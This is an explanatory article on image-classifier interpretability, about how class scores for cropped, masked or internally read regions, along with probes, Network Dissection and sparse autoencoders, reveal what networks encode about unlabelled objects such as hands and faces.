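# Finding out what an image classifier encodes about unlabelled objects from the classes it predicts for parts of an image

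## Image classifiers, their fixed labels, and objects that have no label

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a photograph and returns a name for what it shows. The developers fix the list of possible names, called classes, before training. The best-known list has 1,000 classes and comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Photographs contain many things that the list leaves out, and a network may learn to detect some of them anyway. One way to check is to select part of a photograph and see which classes that part most supports.

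ImageNet has classes for several fish, so a network given a photograph of a person in a hat holding up a fish may well classify the whole picture as "tench", a freshwater species. If only the hand is selected, the network can't give the right answer because no class means "hand", but it still ranks all 1,000 class names. The top-ranked name can have several explanations, which are hard to tell apart. "Tench" may come first because anglers hold up tench in the training photographs, because the selection included a piece of the fish, or because the network had already mixed information from the fish into its processing of the hand. "Mitten" may come first because of the hand's shape.

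An unlabelled object, such as a hand, appears in the training images but is not among the classes the network was trained to predict. A region is the selected part of the image, and can be a box, a segment that follows the object's outline, or a set of positions in one of the network's layers. A proxy label is a class name the network predicts for an unlabelled object because members of that class resemble the object or often appear with it.

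### From pixels to class names

A photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional network, the older of the two common designs, slides a set of small pattern detectors across this grid. Each detector, or channel, produces one number at every position, and the number is large where its pattern occurs. Each later layer does the same with the numbers from the layer before it. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) picture a layer's output as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and the third for the channels. The values of all channels at one position form an activation vector. In GoogLeNet, the network they studied, early layers detect edges and later ones detect shapes and parts of objects, such as a dog's floppy ears.

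Each activation depends on a limited part of the photograph, its receptive field. The field is a few pixels wide in the first layer and widens with each layer, because each position takes input from neighbouring positions in the layer below. In the last layers, it can cover most of the photograph, so an activation vector at the hand's position may carry information about the fish.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, describe the last steps for networks that average each channel over all positions before classifying. One of their networks ends in a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 1,024 channels. A photograph thus becomes 196 activation vectors and, after averaging, a single list of 1,024 numbers, F(1) to F(1024). The class head, a final linear layer, holds one weight w for every pairing of a class with a channel, and computes for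 each class c

S(c) = w(c,1) × F(1) + w(c,2) × F(2) + … + w(c,1024) × F(1024)

This number is the class score, or logit. The sum can include evidence from objects other than the one the class names. For example, if a channel that is active on fingers helps to separate tench from goldfish in the training photographs, training will tend to raise the weight from that channel to "tench". An object without a label can therefore affect the scores of labelled classes.

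Class scores can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / [exp(S(1)) + exp(S(2)) + … + exp(S(1000))]

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the thousand results add up to one. A course page at Calvin University compares this to turning players' skill scores into their chances of winning. The comparison also shows a weakness of softmax, which has no output for "none of these", just as a game must have a winner even when every player is poor. With three classes, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and scores of −8, −9 and −10 give exactly the same probabilities.

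In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) pointed a webcam at a person with no ImageNet object in view, and no class received a high probability. They were more surprised that the probabilities changed substantially with tiny changes in the image, often just camera noise. A single prediction for a region that contains no object from the classifier's label list is therefore not very reliable.

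Scores are also preferable to probabilities because a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximised the class score when they generated images to suit a chosen class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Scores and probabilities rank the classes in the same order, but the difference matters when comparing two regions or measuring the effect of a change. A region score is therefore the list of class scores that a method assigns to one region. Its top classes are the few with the highest scores, usually five.

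*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the other common design, the vision transformer. This network cuts the photograph into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. An image 224 pixels square gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network adds one extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each vector take in information from all the others, so from the first layer on, the vector for a patch over the hand can contain information from the whole scene. In the original design, the class head receives only the final state of the class token. The head is never trained on the patch vectors, so applying it to them is extrapolation.

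### The 1,000 classes

ImageNet takes its concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers of a yearly contest chose 1,000 classes from the more than 21,000 concepts with images. They drew the first set at random and removed obscure entries by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 classes, dropping some that were hard to locate in a picture, such as "New Zealand beach", and in 2012 they swapped 90 others for breeds of dog. The list has not changed since. The training set has 1,281,167 photographs with one label each. Crowd workers confirmed that each photograph contained the labelled object but did not record what else was in it.

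ImageNet's *browse synsets* page gives the official list. The table shows how it covers the parts of the photograph with the fish.

| Part of the photograph | Classes that name it | Classes that might stand in for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 16 kinds, counting sharks and rays; among them tench, coho and sturgeon | |
| Hat | No general class. Cowboy hat, sombrero, mortarboard, bonnet, bearskin (with busby and shako), pickelhaube, crash helmet, football helmet, bathing cap, shower cap | Wig, ski mask |
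| Hand | None | Mitten, Band Aid, objects that people hold |
| Face | None | Mask, sunglasses, wig |
| Person | Only groom, ballplayer and scuba diver | Items of clothing |

Searching the list for body parts returns a few false matches. "Ear" means an ear of grain, "hip" means a rose hip, and "head" is a synonym for a promontory.

Russakovsky and colleagues report that no class may be an ancestor of another in the hierarchy, so a list that includes "cowboy hat" and "sombrero" cannot also include "hat". No such rule explains why the list has no "hand" class.

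Hats and hands are therefore different test cases. If a network classifies a fedora as "cowboy hat" and "sombrero", the labels are nearly right and easy to interpret, but they are weaker evidence of learning without labels because the network was trained on thousands of labelled examples of similar hats. No class on the list is closely related to hands. If a network encodes hands, it learned to do so while being trained to classify other things, but every class it predicts for a hand is a proxy label that somebody has to interpret.

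The rule against ancestors did not keep the classes distinct. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that "sunglasses" and "sunglass" are two classes with the same content, and that the definitions of "laptop" and "notebook" overlap. If both members of such a pair appear among a region's top classes, they amount to one piece of evidence. Kisel and colleagues also estimate that between 15 and 21 percent of the validation photographs, which researchers use to measure accuracy, show objects from more than one class. Dog breeds make up 120 of the 1,000 classes. Five classes drawn at random will include at least one breed about 47 percent of the time, so a terrier among the top classes for a hand may not mean anything.

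Unlabelled objects such as faces are common in ImageNet photographs. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) used a detector and crowd workers to mark faces in 1,431,093 pictures, and found 562,626 faces in 243,198 of them (17 percent). Faces appeared in 58.9 percent of clothing pictures and 47.6 percent of musical instrument pictures, but in under 2 percent of bird pictures. The count covers only faces, but judging from these figures, hands are probably about as common in photographs of things that people wear, play or hold.

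### One place, many classes

Researchers usually start with a class and look for the parts of an image that matter to it. Saliency, or attribution, is an estimate of how much a part of the input or of a layer contributed to an output, and a saliency map displays these estimates as a heat map over the image. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) explains the simplest version, which Zeiler and Fergus published in 2014. They moved a small grey square across a photograph and recorded how far the score of the target class fell at each location. For a picture of a Pomeranian, the score depended strongly on the dog's face. Later methods save time by computing gradients, which measure how fast the score would change with a small change in each pixel or internal activation, but they too produce each map for a single class.

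For a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues drew a separate map for each of the five classes with the highest scores. The map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. One could do the same for all 1,000 classes and arrange the numbers in a table, with a row for each position and a column for each class. A saliency map is one column of this table. Somebody interested in the hand needs the row for a position over the hand, which contains the numbers for every class at that position.

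Olah and colleagues built an interface for reading such rows and published it in the journal *Distill* in March 2018. It grew out of demonstrations Alexander Mordvintsev made in 2015, which Chris Olah combined with attribution in 2017. Katherine Ye prototyped the early versions for positions in the image. The team criticized ordinary saliency maps partly because they show one class at a time and do not let the user examine a single point more closely. Their interface estimated how much each position in several layers of GoogLeNet contributed to each of the 1,000 classes. When the user moved the cursor over a position, the legend listed the classes that position supported most.

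They offered the interface as a tool for exploration, called it speculative, and did not report how often the listed classes matched what was at the position. They also warned that a position usually holds several concepts at once, which this display cannot separate, and that other researchers had found many attribution methods unreliable. In their experience, attribution from the higher layers to the output was more consistent than attribution from the pixels.

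### Three meanings of "the network knows about hands"

A classifier might predict "mitten" and "Band Aid" for regions containing hands in one photograph after another. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists speak of representation, and separates states that carry information, states that hold it in a usable form, and states that the system actually uses. Saying that the network knows about hands could therefore mean that it responds to them consistently, that their presence can be read from its activations, or that it uses this information in its decisions.

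Evidence for a consistent response has to come from many photographs and include matched controls, which are regions similar to the tested ones in size, colour and setting but without the object. Baker and colleagues discuss electrical outlets that people see as faces. If an internal state responds to both faces and these outlets, then by the information standard alone it represents "face or something like a face". Similarly, if a classifier predicts the same set of top classes for hands and for bare forearms, that set shows a response to skin.

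Researchers test whether the presence of a hand can be read from a network's activations by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict "hand" or "no hand" from those activations. They then test the probe on photographs that were not used to train it. Activations can contain such information even if the network's training task did not require it. For example, Baker and colleagues cite a network trained only to categorise objects, where a linear decoder could recover the objects' pose from the middle layers. If a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot extract.

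The class head is also a linear readout, but its weights are trained to score the 1,000 listed classes. A probe can therefore detect hands easily even when the top classes show no recognisable sign of them. In a network with 1,024 channels and 1,000 classes, an activation vector can change in at least 24 independent directions without changing any class score.

To show that a network uses the information it encodes, researchers need to intervene. They usually do this by ablation, which means removing a unit, a direction or a part of the image and seeing how the output changes. Probes can't replace this step because activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never access, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes stronger evidence from a network that plays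 the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to read the state of the board from the network's activations, then altered the activations so that a black tile read as white. The network's moves changed to suit a white tile.

Yang and colleagues trained and tested networks on photographs with blurred faces, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Networks can evidently learn the task almost as well without visible faces. This result doesn't show whether a network trained on photographs with visible faces relies on them, though it is easily mistaken for evidence about that. Finding out would require an intervention on that network.

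How accurately a probe recovers information from a network's activations can be a poor guide to whether the network uses that information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. They copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another and checked whether the count changed. In the middle layers, copying the vector of a single shape from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though a probe recovered the count from such vectors only poorly. In the final layers, the probe was more than 90 percent accurate on the shape vectors, but copying them had no effect. At the output of the last layer, copying them could hardly have had an effect, since the class head takes only the class token as input. The experiment used one network and artificial images, so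 it shows that the two measures can disagree but not how often they do in classifiers of ordinary photographs.

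## What classifiers have been found to learn without labels

Training changes a classifier's weights only to reduce its errors on the labels, so it does not directly reward the detection of unlabelled objects such as hands or faces. A channel that responds to an unlabelled object can still emerge if the object helps to predict a label. For example, faces are spread unevenly over ImageNet's classes, so a face is evidence for clothing and against birds. An object that appears equally often with every class provides no such evidence, so whether an object helps to tell the classes apart matters more than how common it is in the training photographs.

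### Early detectors for faces and household objects

Yosinski and colleagues gave this explanation in 2015 for something they noticed while watching a network respond to live webcam video. Their program displayed the activations of every layer. The network was nearly identical to AlexNet, the 2012 convolutional network, and they had trained it on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 channels, each a grid of 13 by 13 positions. By moving themselves and various objects in front of the camera, they found channels that followed faces, shoulders and text, although none of the 1,000 classes is for faces or text.

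Channel 151 of conv5 responded to faces despite changes in size, pose, lighting and surroundings. The nine training images that activated it most all showed human faces, but it also responded to the faces of a cat and of lions, so labelling it a human face detector from those nine images would have been too narrow. The team also found conv5 much steadier than the last three layers, so a network can respond reliably to an object while the class names it returns for that object keep changing. These observations are demonstrations, however, because the team chose what to show the camera and did not report how often the detectors failed.

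Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) ran a more systematic study in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They trained an AlexNet-type network on 2.4 million photographs from Places, a collection labelled with 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery. None of the labels marked the objects in a scene. For comparison, they examined a network of the same design trained on ImageNet.

For each unit (their word for a channel), the researchers collected the 60 images that activated it most and cut out the area responsible. Crowd workers then named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and classified the theme as a colour, texture, surface, object part, object or scene. The researchers kept a unit's label only if more than 75 percent of its images fitted the theme, as they did for about 60 percent of the units in each layer.

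The area a unit actually depends on was measured by covering images with a small patch at about 5,000 different places and recording how the unit's activation changed. In the last convolutional stage of the ImageNet network, this effective receptive field was about 70 pixels wide on average, although the architecture allows 195. An activation at the hand's position therefore depends on a smaller area than the architecture alone would suggest, at least in this network.

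The last convolutional stage of the scene network has 256 units. Fifteen detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. The lamp units each preferred a different type, and the people units differed in the size of the figures or in what the people were doing. Another 115 units did not detect objects. In the ImageNet network, 15 units detected dogs and several more detected parts of dogs. Most of its detectors matched classes on the list, but the workers also labelled some as detecting people, heads, human faces and legs, and none as detecting hands or hats.

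Zhou and colleagues then tested whether a scene network learns the most common objects or the most useful ones. They used 8,220 photographs of the same 205 kinds of scene, in which people had outlined every object. The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared and at 0.84 with the number of scene types for which it was the most informative object. Usefulness predicted the number of detectors better, as the mechanism implies, but common objects are often useful too, and the result comes from a single network.

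The same team also removed outlined objects from photographs one by one, each time choosing the object whose removal least reduced the score for the correct scene, until the network misclassified the scene. In bedrooms, the bed remained at the end in 87 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for the wall and 21 percent for the window. The scene network evidently relied on beds, though nobody had labelled them for it.

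### Counting detectors with Network Dissection

Crowd workers cannot examine every unit of every network. In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection*, replaced them with a calculation. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel: objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. The method then treats each unit as if its job were to outline one of these concepts:

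1. Run the network on every image in Broden and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Choose a threshold that only 0.5 percent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the annotated pixels of each concept, adding up over all images that have labels of the same category.

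The comparison uses a measure called intersection over union:

overlap = (pixels both marked and annotated) / (pixels marked, annotated or both)

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeds 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold, only the one with the highest overlap becomes the unit's label.

Suppose that across all images with labelled parts, a unit marks 50,000 pixels and heads cover 120,000, with 10,000 pixels in both groups. The union is 50,000 + 120,000 − 10,000 = 160,000 pixels, so the overlap is 10,000 / 160,000 = 0.0625, which is enough for the unit to count as a head detector. Yet four fifths of the pixels it marked lie outside any head, and it missed more than nine tenths of the head pixels. Some of this mismatch is harmless, because a coarse grid can't follow an outline and the threshold keeps only the strongest responses. But a "detector" in these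 counts is only a unit whose strongest responses match one concept better than the others, and it may be far from reliable.

The cut-off also makes it harder for units that detect small things to pass. If hands covered only 1,500 pixels in the same images, a unit that marked 50,000 pixels, including all 1,500 of those, would have an overlap of 1,500 / 50,000 = 0.03, which is below the cut-off. A unit could raise its score by marking fewer pixels, but the second step largely fixes how many it marks.

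Bau and colleagues asked human raters to check their automatic labels for units in an AlexNet trained on scenes. For the units in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels written by other people.

The number of object detectors in that layer comes from a companion paper by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*. It compares AlexNet with ResNet, a later and much deeper convolutional network.

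| Network | Training labels | Units that detect an object | Different objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet classes | 49 | 21 |
| ResNet | ImageNet classes | 858 | 75 |
| AlexNet | Kinds of scene | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | Kinds of scene | 774 | 84 |

In both ImageNet networks, more units detect dogs than any other object, as expected given how many dog breeds are among the ImageNet classes. Both networks also have units that detect people. AlexNet also has units that detect sky, grass and trees, none of which is an ImageNet class.

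Heads and hands count as parts in this scheme, so the table leaves them out. Bau and colleagues showed the number of part detectors in a bar chart without stating the totals. Their examples from the ImageNet-trained AlexNet include units for heads, muzzles, legs and wheels, but none for hands. People who independently described the same units called the head unit "face" and the muzzle unit "animal face".

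There is direct evidence that ImageNet classifiers develop units for persons, faces, heads and legs. The only reason to expect units for hands is that classifiers can learn to detect unlabelled objects that help to predict a label, as fingers might help to identify a fish. The lack of a reported hand unit is weak evidence that none exists, because hands are small and the method favours concepts that cover a larger area.

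Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, came closer to testing the mechanism by retraining networks with new labels. When they retrained an ImageNet AlexNet on scenes, a unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures and corrals. When they retrained a scene network on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors. A little over half of the 256 units kept their concept in each direction. What units detect therefore depends considerably on the task, although the photographs changed along with the labels, and either could have caused the shift.

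### A classifier trained on city names

ImageNet's labels name objects, so a network might develop a face detector as a by-product of learning to recognise animals. City names are less directly tied to objects. In *Deep Visual City Recognition Visualization* (2019), Shi, Khademi and van Gemert trained networks with four architectures to tell photographs of Tokyo from photographs of Pittsburgh, using about 76,000 of each. The networks classified between 98.18 and 99.98 percent of the photographs correctly.

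The team then used Grad-CAM, a saliency method that combines the channels of the last convolutional layer according to their influence on one class score, and kept only the most influential parts of each test photograph. A separate network, trained to recognise 150 kinds of object, labelled the pixels. For each city, the team counted each object's pixels across all the photographs and calculated what share lay in the influential parts.

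Skyscrapers and ground stood out only in Pittsburgh, and signboards and fences only in Tokyo. These are sensible clues to a city, and the training labels did not include them. The shares show where the evidence was located, but not whether a network has a detector for signboards. The network could have been responding to bright colour or dense lettering.

The task may also have been too easy to require objects. Even a network with three convolutional layers scored above 98 percent, and the photographs of each city came from a different collection, so differences in cameras or processing might have been enough to tell the cities apart. Shi and colleagues observed that shallow networks responded to the sky or to scattered patches. They also compared the maps of influential regions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The average difference was 0.31 to 0.45 between architectures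 and 0.23 to 0.27 between two training runs of the same architecture. Evidence that one network relies on an unlabelled object therefore does not show that another network does.

### Object parts and whole objects in vision transformers

Single channels are harder to interpret in vision transformers, where one channel often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions that combine many channels. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few recurring components:

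x ≈ b + z(1) × d(1) + z(2) × d(2) + …

Here b is a fixed vector, each d is a learned direction called a feature, and z is the strength of that feature in the vector being described. The autoencoder sets all but a few of the strengths to zero, so only a few features describe each vector.

In 2025, Kim, Kim and colleagues trained such autoencoders on every layer of three transformers (*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*). One transformer had learned from class labels, one (CLIP) from image captions and one (DINOv2) from images alone. The team labelled about 6,600 features by hand. Features in early layers respond mostly to colours and lines, and those in later layers to parts of objects and whole objects. One feature in a middle layer responds to the foreheads of many different animals. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field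 found features easier to interpret than single channels in every layer.

In the team's analysis of the ImageNet class "freight car", a feature for freight cars near the end of the network receives input from features for wheels, containers and graffiti. Graffiti is not an ImageNet class, but it often appears on the freight cars in the training photographs, so it helps predict the label.

Kim and colleagues removed features of this kind for seven classes that other researchers had linked to misleading clues. Accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, falling from 84.9 to 84.8 percent, but the network became better at distinguishing photographs that show only the misleading clue from photographs of the real class. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network had therefore been using the unlabelled clues. However, the feature labels rest on human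 judgement, and the team acknowledges that some subjectivity is unavoidable.

A region usually covers several patches, so it also matters whether a transformer encodes which patches belong together. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that, in networks trained without labels, the patches most similar to a given patch tend to lie on the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* with a probe that takes the activation vectors of two patches and predicts whether they lie on the same object.

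An ordinary linear probe is unsuitable for this task. It adds up evidence from each patch separately, whereas the question is whether the two match. The team's best probe instead multiplies the two vectors together. In simplified form, it computes

score = (Wx) · (Wy)

where x and y are the activation vectors, W is a learned matrix that picks out the relevant directions, and the dot stands for multiplying the two results entry by entry and adding up. The score is high if both patches point the same way along those directions.

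On DINOv2-Large, the probe correctly predicted whether two patches lay on the same object for 90.2 percent of pairs. Always predicting "different" would be correct for 72.6 percent, because most pairs lie on different objects, and a threshold on the distance between the two patches' vectors reaches 77.2 percent. Probes that assigned each patch to a kind of object and then compared the kinds did worse than the multiplying probe, which suggests that the network encodes more than the kind of object. In a test picture with identical red cars, the middle layers separated one car from another, while the last layers increasingly grouped the cars together.

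DINOv2 learned without labels, so its 90 percent does not carry over to an ImageNet classifier. For a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, the study's first and second versions give opposite impressions:

| Network | First version | Second version (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 76.3% | 84.2% |
| CLIP, trained on captions | 84.2% | 82.9% |
| MAE, trained to fill in missing patches | 82.9% | 76.3% |

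In the first version, Li and colleagues reported that the ability was markedly weaker in networks trained on ImageNet labels. They suggested that because these labels name only the main object in a photograph, training on them does not reward grouping patches into objects. The second version gives the same three percentages but assigns them to different networks, so that MAE is now the weak one. The second version is probably right, because a caption in the first version's appendix already described MAE as staying close to the 72.6 percent baseline. If so, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels does encode which patches belong together, scoring 11.6 points above the baseline, and the suggested explanation is no longer needed.

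The probe indicates only that two patches belong to the same object, not what the object is, such as a hand. The team says it has not shown a causal link between this grouping and performance on other tasks.

### What a search of single units gets wrong

A unit's label describes its strongest responses and can leave out weaker ones. Channel 2 of conv5 in Yosinski and colleagues' network responded most strongly to dog faces. The nine images that activated it most were consistent with that and none contained a flower, but the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. Bau and colleagues show a unit of another network that responds to both horses and dogs, and one that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets.

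The threshold in Network Dissection makes units look more specialised than they are. Zhou and colleagues found that, with a looser threshold, a unit that detected paintings and another that detected horses both matched the colour brown best. A strong response from the "horse" unit is therefore better evidence of a horse than a moderate one, which may come from any brown surface. They also point out that the method can find only concepts labelled in its collection. It would miss a unit for the corner of a room, which has no label, and might reject a unit for the legs of wooden stools because the legs cover too little of the area labelled "chair".

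A concept can also be spread over many units. Imagine a layer with two channels, A for faces and B for wheels, and replace them with two mixtures:

U = (A + B) / √2 and V = (A − B) / √2

Faces and wheels both activate U, while V is positive for faces and negative for wheels. U no longer stands for one concept, but no information is lost, since (U + V) / √2 gives A back exactly. Bau and colleagues mixed all 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes in the same way, using a random rotation. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, although later layers could undo the rotation and produce the same output. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and found a smaller but clear drop.

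The number of detectors found in a network depends on both what the network encodes and how it arranges that information among its channels. A linear probe can weigh all channels together, so it would read faces from mixtures of the channels as easily as from the original channels. Even if no single unit responds to hands, the network may still encode them in a combination of units.

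## Scoring a region by cropping or masking the image

A classifier scores whole photographs, so a researcher who wants class scores for one region, such as a hand, has to edit the photograph or look inside the network. The simple edits are to crop the photograph to the hand and classify the crop, or to mask the hand and record which class scores fall. Both work on any classifier that returns its scores, whereas reading scores from hidden layers requires access to the network's internals.

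### Choosing the region

Researchers can choose a region by drawing a box by hand, dividing the photograph into a fixed grid, or using a program to find segments. A box is quick to draw, but a box around a hand holding a fish will nearly always include some of the fish. A fixed grid prevents researchers from picking a convenient region, but its cells cut through objects. Segmentation programs group neighbouring pixels of similar colour. A common one, SLIC, spreads centres over the image, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre in colour and position, recalculates the centres, and repeats the last two steps until the centres barely change. Its segments tend to follow outlines, but it may group a bare hand with the forearm or split a tattooed hand into several segments.

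*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) compares a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 49 SLIC segments for explaining the predictions of three ImageNet networks on 1,000 photographs. It uses several formulas to calculate how important each region is. An explanation scored well if covering the regions it rated unimportant left the prediction intact, but covering those it rated important did not. Four of the formulas averaged between 14.6 and 15.8 percent with the grid and between 17.1 and 18.0 percent with SLIC, so changing the regions made more difference than switching among these formulas. The test concerned support for the predicted class, so it doesn't show which kind of region gives the most informative class names for a hand.

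The exact framing also affects which class is predicted. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) framed each ImageNet photograph in 324 ways, at 36 scales and nine positions. A ResNet-50 classified 75.75 percent of the photographs correctly with the standard framing, but for 96.78 percent at least one of the 324 framings gave the right class. Guessing 324 of the 1,000 classes at random would include the right one for 32.4 percent. Someone who keeps adjusting a box around a hand to get "mitten" may therefore well succeed, and the result would mean little. It is safer to draw the regions before anyone reads the class names.

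### XRAI ranks segments for a chosen class

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, presented a method that assembles a region from the segments that most support a given class:

1. Segment the photograph at six levels of coarseness, so that small and large segments overlap, and extend each segment by five pixels to include its edges.
2. Calculate how much each pixel contributes to the chosen class.
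3. Select the segment with the highest average contribution per pixel, then keep adding the next best one until the selection covers the photograph.

The second step uses integrated gradients, a saliency method that gradually changes a plain image into the photograph and follows the output along the way. For each pixel value,

contribution = (value in the photograph − value in the plain image) × (average gradient along the way)

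The pixels' contributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the plain image. With a black plain image, a black pixel always contributes zero because the first bracket is zero. In a picture of a black beetle, the contributions therefore came from the bright background. To avoid this, XRAI uses two plain images, one black and one white.

XRAI ranks the segments of an image for a given class, such as "tench", whereas scoring a hand means ranking the classes for one segment. One can do this by calculating the contributions for all 1,000 classes and adding up each class's contributions within the outline of the hand. These should be contributions to class scores rather than probabilities, because the probability of a class also falls when another class's score rises. Kapishnikov and colleagues describe a picture of a cat and a dog in which adding the cat raises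 the probability of "cat" from near 0 to 1, and adding the dog lowers it to 0.6, so the dog's contribution to "cat" is −0.4.

A high rank also doesn't mean that the segment shows the class. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) used XRAI to find which parts of an app's screen led a network to predict that users could tap a certain element. The influential parts were not necessarily tappable themselves. The study also warns against comparing XRAI values between images, which rules out averaging them over many photographs of hands, so it is safer to use the ranks within each photograph.

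### Two procedures and an example

For a crop, the researcher cuts out the region, enlarges it to the network's input size, often 224 by 224 pixels, and classifies it:

crop score(c) = S(c) for the enlarged region

For a mask, the researcher classifies the photograph twice, once intact and once with the region replaced by something else:

mask score(c) = S(c) for the full photograph − S(c) for the photograph with the region replaced

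*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives this formula for the moving grey square of Zeiler and Fergus. To score a region, one keeps the square, or any other shape, in place and records the classifier's output for all 1,000 classes.

The crop score measures what the region supports by itself, and the mask score measures what the rest of the photograph cannot make up for. Suppose a photograph shows an angler's hand holding a tench, and a network gives these invented scores:

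| Class | Crop of the hand | Full photograph | Hand replaced by grey | Mask score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitten | 8.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Band Aid | 7.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Tench | 3.5 | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| Coho | 2.9 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Crossword puzzle | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.9 | −2.6 |

The crop's top classes are "mitten" and "Band Aid", and the mask's are "tench" and "coho". Both results can be correct, because fingers may add to the evidence for "tench" when they are next to a fish but look more like a mitten on their own. The last row is a reason to be cautious about masking, because the grey patch probably added evidence for a crossword puzzle. The hand can't have been suppressing that evidence to such an extent.

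Mask scores can also miss evidence that occurs twice. If both of the angler's hands are visible, covering one may change the network's output very little, even if the network relies on hands. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that this formula measures a patch's contribution only with the rest of the image present. Covering both hands at once, as well as each separately, would reveal the overlap.

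### How enlarging and framing affect a crop

*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) points out that convolutional networks have to learn from the training photographs to treat large and small versions of an object alike. Standard training helps by enlarging a random rectangle of each photograph to the input size. The rectangle usually covers between 8 and 100 percent of the photograph, according to *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020), so the smallest rectangles make objects about 3.5 times as large as they would be in the full photograph (1/√0.08). Cropping to a hand that fills 8 percent of the photograph stays within this range, but cropping to one that fills 2 percent makes it about seven times as large, twice the maximum in training.

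The random rectangles also affect what the network learns about hands. Each rectangle keeps the label of its photograph, so if one contains little besides an angler's hand, training still rewards the network for predicting "tench". The network may then predict "tench" for a crop that contains no fish.

Enlarging also makes the crop blurry, since it spreads the same detail over more pixels. Cutting the region from the original file, rather than from a copy already reduced to 224 pixels, keeps more detail. Many convolutional networks accept smaller inputs, so one could skip the enlargement, but that creates another mismatch. Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels on whole photographs at several sizes. Its accuracy was 77.0 percent at 224 pixels, 65.4 percent at 128 and 29.4 percent at 64. Part of this loss must come from the detail removed by shrinking the photographs.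 But at 64 pixels, the last layer's grid also shrinks from 7 by 7 positions to 2 by 2, and the share of zeros among the averaged activations rises from 0.5 to 29.8 percent, so the class head receives values unlike those in training.

A tight box cuts off context that some networks need. Taesiri and colleagues found that zooming in on the centre improved the accuracy of all the ImageNet-trained networks they tested but not of CLIP, which has trouble with tightly cropped objects. When the region being scored is a hand, context is also the main source of error, because a wider box takes in the fish. Scoring a series of gradually wider boxes can separate the effect of the hand from that of the fish. If "tench" appears among the top classes only once the box includes scales, the fish is probably the reason.

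Small changes to the crop box affect the class probabilities more than the ranking of the classes. *What did MobileNet learn?*, an interactive web page, lets visitors drag a box over any picture and sends the enlarged crop to a small ImageNet classifier. For a drawing of a kitten, the probability of "tabby cat" varied greatly between boxes that all contained the whole animal, while the order of the top five classes changed much less. This is a single observation on a drawing, but the test is easy to repeat on photographs of hands.

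### What to put in place of the region

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so masking the hand means replacing its pixels with others. Bau calls the choice of mask arbitrary, and the common choices fail in different ways.

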